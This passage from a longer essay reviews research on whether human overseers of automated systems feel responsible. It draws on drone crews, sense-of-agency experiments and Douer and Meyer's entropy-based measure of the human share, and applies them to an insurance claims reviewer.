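Lee also met people who were hardly troubled. One former crew member, Ken, missed the thrill of planning a successful attack, and his wife agreed that the work had not affected him much. Lee says very few people were so positive. Most were in between, and many found the work both exhausting and fulfilling. These interviews can show that guilt occurs among drone crews, but not how common it is.

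*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) reports on a survey of 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had seen at least one traumatic event through their work. About 6% met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The risk was higher among those who had more often felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death, whether or not they had expected the danger to bystanders. It was also higher among those who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders, so felt responsibility was not the only predictor of symptoms.

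In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) studied moral injury in about 370 active-duty drone personnel. They asked participants how often they had experienced 16 kinds of combat event through their work and how much support they had from colleagues and leaders. They measured moral injury with the Moral Injury Events Scale, which has nine items about betrayal and acts that violate a person's morals. The drone personnel's answers fell into three groups: what they had witnessed, what they had done themselves, and whether others had betrayed them.

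Overall, combat events were about twice as strongly related to moral injury as social support was. The link was especially strong for events that involved non-combatants or a sense of responsibility, which fits the view that drone crews hold themselves responsible for some outcomes.

However, the links with non-combatants and responsibility were strongest for the part of the scale about witnessing, which needn't involve guilt. Someone who watches a murder may feel horror or helplessness without thinking it was their fault. The scale also asks whether people have experienced morally troubling events, so it partly measures the same thing as the questions about combat, and that overlap could explain some of the correlation.

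### From guilt to felt responsibility

According to a 2023 review summarised in Duque's *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field*, many drone crew members frequently report guilt or shame about how they conduct operations. People usually feel guilty about things they regard as at least partly their own doing, so this finding, together with cases such as Jamie's and Jake's, is good evidence that drone crews do not generally lose their sense of responsibility for killing. If Jake had believed that the aircraft, his commanders or the distance relieved him of responsibility, he might have been sad about the killing, but his guilt would be hard to explain.

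The argument doesn't work for every kind of distress. Campo reports that a third of first kills produced negative emotions, but these weren't always guilt. One crew member said he didn't feel guilty but would still prefer not to kill. He could have felt this regret while feeling responsible and believing he had done the right thing, or while thinking that responsibility lay with whoever ordered the strike.

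Distance could still reduce drone crews' guilt without eliminating it. If killing by drone halved the guilt that a person would have felt at close range, many crew members would still feel guilty, and Cummings would still be right that the technology acts as a moral buffer. To measure the effect of distance, researchers would have to compare drone crews with people who had killed in similar circumstances by other means. Campo had no such comparison. His results count against the claim that distance removes crews' reactions, but he accepts that it may weaken them.

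Guilt may also come too late to make anyone careful. One of Campo's interviewees felt proud and excited after a strike and became uneasy a few days later, when he was alone with his thoughts. Another began to imagine the dead man's child growing up without a father, and broke down about two weeks after the kill. A feeling of responsibility can only make an overseer check a decision if she has it before the decision is made. The 22 crew members who held back from a strike are therefore more relevant to oversight than all the evidence of guilt.

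Numbness and guilt can occur in the same person. Jake is one example, and the Air Force's 2014 figures suggest that numbness and distress together are fairly common among the worst affected. Of the 47 operators who met the symptom criteria, 29 reported emotional numbness and 31 reported disturbing memories of a military experience, so at least 13 reported both. The numbness may have been towards their families rather than the people on their screens, and disturbing memories don't necessarily involve guilt. But someone who seems cold may still have felt responsible, since the coldness may be a reaction to the distress.

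It is hard to say whether the research understates or overstates how troubled crews are. They have good reasons to hide their symptoms. Yackley says that taking a common type of antidepressant puts an operator on non-flying status, and some doctors have told operators that they can't be traumatised because they never deployed. Crews also face stigma within the military, where some people regard them as inferior to pilots of crewed aircraft. But this stigma could also lead them to exaggerate their emotional involvement to stress how serious and demanding their work is.

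Surveys of drone crews may make the job look less harmful than it is because of who is recruited and who stays. WRVO (2011) reports that the Air Force tries to recruit emotionally well-adjusted people with "good values" for drone work. Such people may be less likely to develop PTSD, and more likely to feel responsible for what they do, than people who oversee ordinary computer systems. People who have had the worst experiences may also leave, which Colon Rivera and colleagues raise as a possible explanation for some of their more complicated results. A survey of those who remain would then miss some of the crew members who feel the most guilt.

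Crew members can also feel more or less responsible than they are. A crew shares responsibility for a strike with the commanders who authorise it and the intelligence staff who identify the target, so a sensor operator who feels only partly responsible may be right. Johnny, a pilot in Lee's study, felt responsible for an attack he could hardly have prevented. His crew was watching over soldiers on the ground when a bomb hidden under a puddle destroyed their vehicle. Neither the crew nor the soldiers' detectors had been able to find the bomb. He still felt that protecting the soldiers had been his job, and the incident stayed with him.

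The US Congress has ordered a study that may provide better evidence. According to the Special Operations Association of America, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to examine PTSD, moral injury, burnout and other problems among drone operators and the intelligence staff who support them. The study would be most useful here if it also measured how responsible they feel for strikes, and did the same for crews of conventional aircraft.

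Findings about Reaper crews may not apply to the war in Ukraine. Both Reaper crews and Ukrainian drone pilots see their targets through a camera, but Reaper crews work in physical safety, while many Ukrainian pilots fly small drones from positions near the front, where the enemy can attack them. This would make the Ukrainian pilots' fear, anger and guilt harder to separate. Xue and colleagues cite a rate of 21.5% for complex PTSD, a more severe form of the disorder, among Ukrainian personnel exposed to combat. That figure covers combat troops in general and doesn't measure whether drone pilots feel responsible for the people they kill.

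### People on a screen and rows in a table

Drone crews show that people can work through a screen, from far away, and still feel responsible for what happens. The insurer's claims reviewer might not. A Reaper crew may watch a man with his family for weeks and then see the family grieve after the strike. The reviewer learns almost nothing about the patient unless she opens the file. After she approves the denial, the next case appears, and she probably never finds out if the patient gets worse.

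The reviewer's job differs in other ways too. A pilot releases the missile and a sensor operator keeps the camera on the target, sometimes while aiming the laser that guides it. Both play a clear physical part in the killing, whereas the reviewer confirms what software has already proposed. Drone crews also know that others are watching. Commanders and intelligence agencies can see the live video of a strike, and the squadron may show the recording at its morning briefing. One veteran told Lee that you can't hide things. The reviewer, however, may go months without anyone asking about a particular denial.

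Any of these differences could explain why drone crews still feel responsible, and the research doesn't separate them. It is therefore too early to conclude that showing the reviewer a photograph of the patient would make her more careful. Campo's results on high-definition video and long tracking suggest that more detail may add little once people can see who will be harmed. But the reviewer can't yet see the patient, so a photograph might affect her more than a sharper picture affected the crews.

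Intelligence analysts are a little closer to the claims reviewer's position, because they watch events on a screen and somebody else fires. In Prince and colleagues' survey, they were more distressed than other staff in their units but had about the same low rate of PTSD symptoms. The survey did not measure how responsible they felt. Analysts also see people on their screens, unlike an officer who checks a software-generated list of targets. That officer's work has more in common with the claims reviewer's than with a Reaper crew's, even if he serves in the same military as the crew.

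## How automation weakens the feeling of having acted

A claims reviewer presses a button to send a denial, and an officer might press one to approve a software-generated list of targets. Nothing happens until they press it, but by then the software has already compared the options and picked one, and the person may not feel that they caused the result. They would then lack a sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists can study the sense of agency in laboratory tasks that involve no victim and no distance, which helps separate the effect of automation from other things that might make an overseer feel detached.

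### The feeling and the judgement

Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on immediately feels that she caused it, without having to work it out. She may notice this feeling only when the bulb fails. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) distinguish this feeling of agency from the judgement of agency, which people make afterwards when they consider who or what caused an outcome. The two can differ. A reviewer might approve forty denials in a morning without any sense of having done much, then conclude that evening that she had caused them all.

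Researchers measure the judgement by asking people how far they caused something, but people may play down their part to avoid blame. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* (2024) points out that Milgram's volunteers may have been making an excuse when they said that they were only following orders. To avoid this problem, researchers need a measure that doesn't look like a question about responsibility.

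The most common indirect measure of the feeling of having acted uses intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they are. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original method, in which participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. When the key causes the tone, people tend to place the press too late and the tone too early. Most of the experiments on automation use a simpler method, in which participants estimate the delay between the action and its effect.

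Suppose the real delay between a press and a tone is 1,500 milliseconds. People are bad at judging such short times, so researchers average each participant's estimates over many trials and compare conditions. If a participant's estimates average 1,300 milliseconds when she chooses the action and 1,700 when a computer chooses it, researchers infer that she had a weaker sense of agency when the computer chose.

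### The autopilot experiment

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this method with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who had no particular expertise in flying aircraft. The participants supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft blocked its path, avoiding it required choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to put it into effect. The researchers divided these steps between the participant and the autopilot in four ways.

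| Level of automation | Who chose the heading | Who set it | Who pressed the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three steps | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Decision | Autopilot | Participant | Participant |
| Decision and setting | Autopilot | Autopilot | Participant |
| Everything | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

A message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the press. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. When the autopilot did everything, a green light and a sound marked the moment it acted, and participants estimated the delay from that point. Each person completed nine trials at each level of automation, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

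With each increase in automation, the delay seemed longer and people rated their own part lower. Within each person, the two measures had an average correlation of −0.84, though each correlation rested on only four points. The effect on time estimates came from the two longer delays, since the estimates did not differ significantly at the shortest one.

In the first three rows of the table, participants pressed the same button and timed the same gap, from their press to the message. Their sense of agency still fell when the autopilot chose the heading, and fell again when it also set the wheel. Pressing the final button did not make up for leaving the decision to the machine, but it did contribute, since ratings dropped further when participants only watched. The third row is close to the reviewer's job, in which the software has done everything except press "approve".

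However, the lower agency ratings were at least partly accurate, because a participant who only pressed the button contributed less to the manoeuvre than one who chose the heading. Participants could also see how much the autopilot was doing, and some may have given the ratings that seemed logical rather than reporting what they felt. The time estimates are less open to that objection, but they come from 13 people who were avoiding simulated collisions.

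### Prompts, balloons and joysticks

A larger experiment found a similar pattern with a much simpler task. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, divided 180 people into three groups. The first group pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds later. The second group pressed it after an alert from the computer, and the third group left the computer to trigger the tone. Everyone then reproduced the delay by pressing the space bar twice. On average, the first group's reproductions were 29 milliseconds too short, the second group's were 31 milliseconds too long, and the third group's were 84 milliseconds too long.

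These differences are small compared with the delays, and individual estimates varied by hundreds of milliseconds. But a prompt was enough to change the second group's estimates, even though they still pressed the key themselves and chose when to press it. Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters during each trial. The heavier load affected only the prompted group, whose average error rose from 2 milliseconds to 61. An overseer handling several tasks might therefore lose more of the feeling of having acted than one who can concentrate, although a memory test is limited evidence for this.

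*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) came closer to varying automation while holding real control constant. In the study, 43 students played a game in which a computer inflated an on-screen balloon. Each pump earned money, but the student lost it all if the balloon burst. In every condition the student could stop the pumping at any time and keep the winnings, so she always controlled the most important decision. The researchers varied only how the pumping began. At one extreme, the student pressed any key whenever she liked, and at the other, the computer started by itself.

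As the computer took over more of the start, the students felt less control over the inflation, and their average rating fell from 5.1 out of 7 to 3.8. Some of this drop reflected a real loss of control, because starting is part of inflating a balloon, but it seems large for the loss of such a trivial choice. If the same thing happens in an office, a reviewer could feel less in control simply because the software opens each case for her, even though she has as much power to overturn it as before.

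The students stopped slightly earlier when the computer started the pumping by itself, after about 20.5 pumps on balloons that didn't burst, compared with 21.7 when they pressed a key that the computer had specified. This doesn't fit the worry that a weaker sense of agency makes people reckless. But the pattern isn't clear-cut, because students who started the balloon as they pleased did not differ significantly from the rest. The students were also risking their own money, not a patient's health.

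Automation can strengthen the sense of agency. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked 60 people in two experiments to keep a cursor on a moving target with a joystick. A computer secretly corrected some of their errors. People felt more in control when the computer removed a third of each error than when they had no help, and their ratings began to decline only when it removed more than 90%. They apparently credited themselves with a good performance that was mostly the computer's.

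Participants in that experiment didn't know about the help, but Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier one in which people who did know also felt more in control. A more important difference may be that participants kept their hands on the joystick throughout, and the cursor usually went where they wanted. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews studies with results in both directions. Automation seems more likely to weaken the feeling when it takes over a choice than when it helps someone do what she is already trying to do. For example, software takes over a reviewer's choice when it gives her a finished recommendation, but only helps her when it tidies the wording of a decision she drafted herself.

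Joystick users who did a tenth of the work but felt fully in control overestimated their contribution, while detached overseers underestimate theirs. A strong sense of agency therefore does not prove that an overseer has much control.

### Telling a computer what to do

Didion and colleagues studied people who instruct a computer and leave it to act. Their first experiment adapted an earlier one that paired a human leader with a human follower. In the earlier experiment, the leader showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the action's outcome. Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer that spoke in a synthetic voice.

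The 35 people in the analysis pressed a key and heard a beep. A computer voice then named a direction, such as "left", and a square on the screen moved that way. People underestimated the time between their key press and the beep, were about right on the time between the beep and the voice, and overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. It made no difference whether they chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar and let the computer pick at random.

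People had little reason to care where a square went, so the second experiment used a game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost ten points. It also removed the beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. Among the 47 people in the analysis, estimates of the gap between the key press and the voice were about 42 milliseconds too short on average. Estimates of the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement were about 31 milliseconds too long, an average error not significantly different from zero. Didion and colleagues conclude that people had an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome.

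Participants' explicit judgements were different. They mostly said that they had caused the ghost to move when they had chosen its direction with an arrow key, but mostly denied it when they had pressed the space bar, whether they won or lost points. These judgements were sensible, because the arrow key determined where the ghost went and the space bar only triggered the movement. The reviewer's "approve" button is partly like the space bar, since the software has already picked the outcome, but she can also refuse.

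The finding about judgement is more convincing than the one about the missing feeling. Participants estimated the gap between the computer's voice and the ghost's movement, neither of which was their own action. They never estimated the whole gap from their key press to the movement. The lack of binding may therefore show only that people don't experience a computer's action as their own.

Didion and colleagues adjusted the errors for the length of the delay, apparently with a single calculation for all the gaps. This makes the errors average about zero overall, so if one gap comes out too short, another has to come out too long. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two gaps differed, but weaker evidence that the second produced no binding at all. Didion and colleagues do report a similar pattern in the unadjusted errors from the first experiment.

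They also say that people judged themselves to be the cause when the outcome was meaningful and the instruction was specific. Their data support the claim about specific instructions. But they asked for explicit judgements only in the game, so they can't show that a meaningless outcome would have changed those judgements. They also accept that results from a game about points may not apply well to instructions with serious consequences.

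### Ordering shocks through a person or a robot

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants sent an agent orders to give another volunteer a real, mildly painful electric shock or to withhold it. Participants earned five cents for each shock and watched the victim's hand twitch on a video feed. As commanders, they decided for themselves whether to order a shock, and the agent was either a person or a simple robot that pressed a button. As intermediaries, they passed on the experimenter's orders to a human agent.

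One of the experiments measured the sense of agency by asking participants to estimate the time between sending an order and hearing a tone that accompanied its result. The estimates did not differ between commanders and intermediaries, or between commanders who used a person and those who used a robot. However, only 28 of the 48 participants provided usable estimates. The researchers excluded some because their estimates hardly tracked the real delays, and others because they had almost never or almost always ordered a shock to the victim.

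Nobody in the experiment delivered a shock directly, so Caspar and colleagues can't tell whether participants' sense of agency was equally high or equally low in every role. An earlier study by Caspar and different colleagues found that people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. If that applied here too, commanding and relaying may both have weakened participants' sense of agency.

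Caspar and colleagues also scanned participants' brains while they watched the shocks. The scans of 23 people showed no significant differences between the roles, though with so few people only a large difference would have been detectable. The researchers then compared these scans with those from an earlier experiment in which participants had pressed the shock button themselves. Activity in some regions linked to empathy was lower among people who had given or relayed orders. The two experiments had different participants, so something other than their roles might explain the difference. Some of these regions also respond to the sight of hand movements, so the activity may not have reflected empathy.

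The result is weaker still for people who act through machines. In the comparison of brain regions, commanders who used a human agent had significantly lower activity than people who delivered the shocks, but those who used the robot did not. In the experiment with time estimates, commanders' early brain response to the victim's pain, measured with scalp electrodes, was larger when they used the robot than when they used a person. Caspar and colleagues suggest that a person, unlike a simple robot, can take some of the responsibility.

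Participants were no more willing to hurt someone through the robot. They ordered an average of about 22.5 shocks out of 60 through either agent, and the numbers in the scanning experiment were just as close. This is evidence against the idea that putting any machine between a person and a victim makes harm easier. But the robot only carried out orders, while the insurer's software proposes the decision, so the reviewer is more like an intermediary who receives an order and passes it on.

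In a further experiment with a robot as the agent, the researchers compared those two positions directly. The early brain response to painful shocks was larger when participants decided for themselves than when they relayed the experimenter's decision. The analysis included only 20 people, and two later brain responses showed no clear difference. Still, both this result and the autopilot experiment suggest that it matters who made the decision, even when the person's button press is the same.

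### What intentional binding measures

Much of this evidence depends on the assumption that when a delay seems shorter, the person feels a sense of agency. Critics think it may show only that people believe one event caused another. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, the psychologist Marc Buehner found that delays also seemed shorter when a machine, rather than a person's intentional action, caused the effect. He concluded that this shortening, known as binding, comes from perceiving a causal relationship and doesn't require an intention.

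In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki, Lush and colleagues used virtual reality to test whether binding depends on intentional action. They matched what participants saw and when they saw it, and found the same amount of binding whether or not the participants had acted. A NeuroBanter blog post about the study, *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), attributes the result to "causal binding", in which the brain perceives events as closer together in time when it infers that they have a common cause. If this explanation is right, the intention to act makes no special contribution to binding.

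Attempts to settle the matter have produced conflicting results. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated Suzuki and colleagues' experiment and found that perceived delays shortened more when people acted than when they didn't, which supports the original interpretation. But *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) compared several kinds of triggering event and found nothing that required intention to explain. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), another virtual-reality experiment, participants perceived the longer delays as shorter after passive movements than after active ones, the opposite of what intentional binding predicts.

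Critics of intentional binding complain that it often disagrees with what people report. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) argues that a weak correlation doesn't make either measure invalid, because binding may capture an immediate link between action and outcome, and reports a considered judgement. This is plausible, but it makes binding hard to test as a measure. Berberian and colleagues treated agreement between time estimates and ratings as support for it. If disagreement is also acceptable, neither result is much evidence of whether the measure works.

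The autopilot results are useful even if the critics are right. In all three conditions where participants pressed the button, the press put the new heading into effect, yet the delay seemed longer when the autopilot had chosen the heading. On the critics' account, people perceived a weaker causal link between their press and the outcome when the machine had made the decision. That would still matter for oversight, and it fits the participants' ratings. Didion and colleagues' claim about a missing feeling is easier to challenge, because it rests on time estimates alone and contradicts what people said.

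### Authorship and responsibility

The sense of agency and felt responsibility often go together, but people can have one without the other. A manager may feel responsible for a mistake that an employee made without her knowledge. If a child knocks a guest into a Ming vase, the guest may feel that he broke it but not think he was at fault.

In one of Caspar and colleagues' experiments, participants' time estimates were much the same in every role, but their ratings of responsibility differed. The ratings averaged 86% when people commanded a robot, 76% when they commanded a person and 56% when they relayed the experimenter's orders. The intermediaries were right to feel at least somewhat less responsible than the commanders, because they hadn't made the decision. But they could have refused to pass on an order to shock, and 10 of the 48 participants sometimes did. The difference between commanding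 a robot and commanding a person is less certain, because the two ratings were almost equal in the scanning experiment.

Finding a weaker sense of agency therefore doesn't show that people feel less responsible, let alone that they will be less careful. Pagliari and colleagues suggest only that losing the sense of agency could be a form of moral disengagement. The most direct evidence comes from the commanders in Caspar and colleagues' study. Those whose time estimates suggested a weaker sense of agency tended to order more shocks, as did those who rated themselves less responsible. Both correlations were moderate, at about 0.4. They don't show which caused which, because people who had ordered many shocks had a reason to play down their responsibility when the researchers asked about it at the end.

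An overseer may have a sense of agency even when she does nothing. *Something from nothing* (Weller, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which people felt that they had caused events by deliberately choosing not to act. If an insurer sent out every denial that a reviewer didn't stop, she could feel that a denial was her doing if she had looked at it and decided to let it through. The finding gives no reason to expect that she would feel this about a denial that went out while she was working on another case.

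## How much of the outcome the overseer still determines

A claims reviewer who feels that she contributes little to the insurer's decisions may be right. Checking this requires a measure that doesn't depend on her impression. Douer and Meyer proposed one, the responsibility quantification model, which estimates how much of the variation in a series of decisions comes from the person rather than the machine.

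### The human share

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because the result is certain. Entropy is calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding the results and reversing the sign. If a reviewer denies about one request in five, her decisions are fairly predictable and have an entropy of about 0.72 bits.

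Now suppose that someone trying to guess her next decision can see the software's recommendation first. If she nearly always follows the software, he will rarely be wrong. Douer and Meyer define the human share as the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

Human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the human's choice and Y is the machine's classification. H(X) is the entropy of her choices, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains when the guesser knows Y. H(X|Y) equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. The share is 0 if the machine's output completely predicts her choices and 1 if the two are statistically unrelated.

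Suppose the software recommends denying 200 of 1,000 cases and approving the other 800. The reviewer follows 190 of the recommendations to deny and 792 of the recommendations to approve.

| | Reviewer denies | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends denial | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Software recommends approval | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 198 | 802 | 1,000 |

The joint entropy of the four combinations is 0.844 bits, and the entropy of the software's recommendations is 0.722 bits. The difference, 0.122 bits, is the uncertainty that remains about the reviewer's choices once the recommendations are known. Dividing it by 0.718, the entropy of those choices, gives a human share of about 0.17. Douer and Meyer's 2019 preprint misprints the subtracted term as H(X), which would change the answer to 0.18.

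A more independent colleague might follow 140 of the 200 recommendations to deny and 720 of the 800 to approve. Her share would be about 0.73. She still agrees with the software in 86% of cases, compared with 98% for the first reviewer. But two people who each deny about a fifth of requests would agree by chance about two-thirds of the time.

A larger share isn't necessarily better. A reviewer who ignored both the file and the software and denied a fifth of requests at random would have a share of 1.

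### Why a better machine leaves the person less to decide

Douer and Meyer explain the effect of a machine's ability through signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments distinguish a signal from noise that resembles it. In their experiments, participants did a simplified factory job in which they saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be taller. The heights of good and defective items overlapped, so even a careful inspector would make mistakes.

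An inspector's sensitivity, written d′, is her ability to tell good items from defective ones. It is the distance between the average good item and the average defective one, measured in standard deviations. With a d′ of 0, she could only guess. With a balanced threshold, she is right 69% of the time at a d′ of 1 and 87% of the time at a d′ of 2.3.

She also needs a threshold for rejecting an item, and the best one depends on how common defects are and on the penalty for each kind of mistake. In the experiments, 40% of items were defective. Participants gained a point for every correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Under these rules, someone working alone should reject an item whenever its height is more common among defective items than among good ones.

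A machine's signal changes the inspector's best threshold for rejecting an item. Suppose the inspector has a d′ of 1 and the machine has a d′ of 2.3. When the machine shows a red light, the chance of a defect rises from 40% to 82%, and she should accept the item only if its height is at least about seven times as likely to come from a good item as from a defective one. When the light is green, the chance of a defect falls to 9%, and she should reject the item only if its height favors a defect just as strongly. She will seldom see evidence that strong, because she is poor at telling good items from defective ones by height. An ideal inspector with the same eyesight would overrule the machine in fewer than 2% of cases, and her share in determining the outcome would be only 12%, even with full authority to decide.

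In Douer and Meyer's main numerical example, the human share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. If they are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the person little reason to change her mind.

The dairy factory where the worker's calculated share was zero is an extreme case. Douer calculated that the alerts for an empty milk tank were correct 99.975% of the time. Even if the operator suspected that a tank still held milk, there was a 99.8% chance that it was empty. Checking an empty tank cost about 750 shekels in lost production and flushing a tank with milk in it cost about 5,040, so at these odds the cheapest policy was to obey every alert.

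The overseer can still determine a large share of the outcome, even with an excellent machine, if it is set up to follow different priorities from hers. An insurer might set its software to deny anything doubtful, while the reviewer cares more about missed tumours. She should then rely on the software less than she would if it followed her priorities.

The model also assigns the same human share to approval and veto, because the person and the machine exchange the same information in both arrangements. The shares are equal only because the model doesn't account for time. If the claims reviewer goes home with fifty denials unread, the denials stay unsent if they need her approval but go out if she only has a veto.

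### What people did with the machines

In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University did the rectangle task. The researchers varied how much the heights overlapped to give half the students a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and the other half a d′ of 2.3. Every student judged 100 items with a weak machine (d′ of 1) and 100 with a strong one (d′ of 2.3). The first 50 items with each machine were mainly for practice.

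A second experiment gave 30 students a d′ of 1 and two strong machines. One machine's warning threshold suited the students' payoffs. The other warned of defects so readily that only 51% of its warnings were correct.

Douer and Meyer compared three values for responsibility. Theoretical responsibility is the share a perfectly rational person would have, measured responsibility is the share calculated from what participants did, and subjective responsibility is the participants' own rating from 1 to 7.

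| Participants | Machine | Theoretical | Measured | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak, second experiment | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak, second experiment | Strong but overeager | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation between theoretical and measured responsibility was 0.98, and the correlation between measured and subjective responsibility was 0.94. Both come from only six group averages, two of which are for the same combination of person and machine. Group averages don't show whether each individual judged her own contribution accurately. A high correlation is also compatible with large errors, as happened with the weak participants when they used the strong machine.

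Those participants' optimal share of responsibility was 12%, but they took 46%, which made the results worse. Their combined sensitivity with the machine was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better to obey the light every time. The same thing happened in the second experiment and in Douer and Meyer's *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), where 30 participants took a 49% share in the same situation. Douer and Meyer think the participants overestimated their own ability, and some may also have felt silly coming to a laboratory to copy a coloured light.

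People usually fear the opposite from overseers. But participants could inspect a rectangle at a glance, and they learned after each item whether they had been right. The claims reviewer has to open and read a file, and she may never learn of her mistakes. The experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically defer to a better machine, but they don't show whether people will keep making an effort when checking is tedious.

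As predicted, participants also relied much less on the overeager machine than on the other strong machine, even though both were equally good at telling defects from good items. So an overseer who often overrules accurate software may be responding sensibly to how readily it flags problems.

The subjective ratings are weaker evidence about felt responsibility than their name suggests. Douer and Meyer asked participants whether they had used the machine's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without the machine. A participant could answer all three questions accurately without considering whether she was accountable for a mistake.

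Another question explicitly asked whether a human aided by the system remained "responsible" for the classification process. Weak participants who had used the strong machine averaged 4.3 out of 7 on this question, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of ratings and found similar patterns across machines. The responsibility question was about people in general, so the raw difference could have several causes, but some participants may have thought a person can contribute little and still be responsible.

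Participants' ratings of their own contribution also depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on their actual contribution. If the same is true in an office, an insurer that constantly praises its software could make reviewers feel they contribute less without changing how often they overrule it. However, this result comes from a statistical analysis of the ratings, and the researchers didn't vary the machine's reputation separately from its performance.

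### Agreement without deference

Two accurate judges will usually agree because both are usually right. Suppose a reviewer reads every file and never looks at the software's recommendation. She and the software are each right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the insurer's rules exclude a fifth of all requests, the two will agree in about 98% of cases, and her share under the formula will be about 0.18.

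That is almost the same as the 0.17 in the earlier example, where the reviewer might have been approving recommendations without reading anything. Here the software has not influenced the reviewer, so the formula can't distinguish deference from independent agreement any better than a simple approval rate can.

In Douer and Meyer's formula, all agreement between the reviewer and the software counts as the machine's contribution, even when the reviewer reached every decision alone. One could defend the low figure because they set out to measure the human's *unique* contribution, and outcomes would hardly change if the insurer dismissed this reviewer and let the software decide. But outcomes would also hardly change if the insurer kept the reviewer and switched off the software.

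The same mistake affects one of Douer and Meyer's mathematical results. They argue that the human share approaches 1 as the person becomes much more capable than the machine, because she will ignore its output and so her choices will be independent of it. But if the machine is better than chance, her choices will still be correlated with its output, since both are correlated with the truth. With the strong machine from the experiments, even an inspector who was always right would have a share of only a little over half.

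To tell deference from agreement, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own prior judgement. Reliance is undefined when the two are the same. If the reviewer's first judgement differed from the software's in 20 cases and she followed the software in 18 of them, her reliance would be 90%.

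An insurer could measure how much its reviewers still determine the outcome by asking them to record a decision before they see the automated recommendation. However, this would force them to read the file, which a deferential reviewer might not normally do. The results would show whether reviewers defer to the recommendation once they have formed an opinion, but not how often they form one in their usual work.

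The formula works for any pattern of choices, but Douer and Meyer's predictions about ideal overseers assume that the person and the machine use unrelated evidence. In their example, a human sees an object while the machine detects its electromagnetic signature. The claims reviewer and the software, however, may both be using the same doctor's note, and if the note is wrong, both can reach the same wrong conclusion.

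People may also give shared evidence too much weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's information as independent of her own when the two partly overlap, and so counts some evidence twice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse than they would be without it. For example, if a reviewer finds a worrying line in the file and the software then recommends denial because of that same line, the recommendation gives her less new information than she might think.

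### Responsibility for a single decision

A human share of 0.17 is an average over many cases, so it doesn't mean that a reviewer who wrongly denies a patient's scan is 17% to blame. In that particular case, if she had overridden the system, the patient would have gotten the scan.

In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) argue that people judge someone's responsibility by whether she made a difference to the outcome and how important her role seemed beforehand. One earlier model, which Douer and Meyer describe, sets a person's responsibility at 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before her choice would make a difference. A reviewer who can overturn a denial on her own scores 1, but she scores ½ if an override also needs the agreement of a manager who would have refused.

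The results of three team experiments in *Finding fault* broadly fit this approach. How much people blamed a team member depended on whether that member's performance had made a difference and on how close it had come to making one. The teams were all human, so blame may work differently when one member is a machine. Still, a reviewer with the final say could have a low average share while being decisive in every case.

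The human share measures how well the machine's output predicts the person's choices, so it can be low even when the person has power over the outcome. A reviewer who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would have a share of zero, although she would have reversed every decision.

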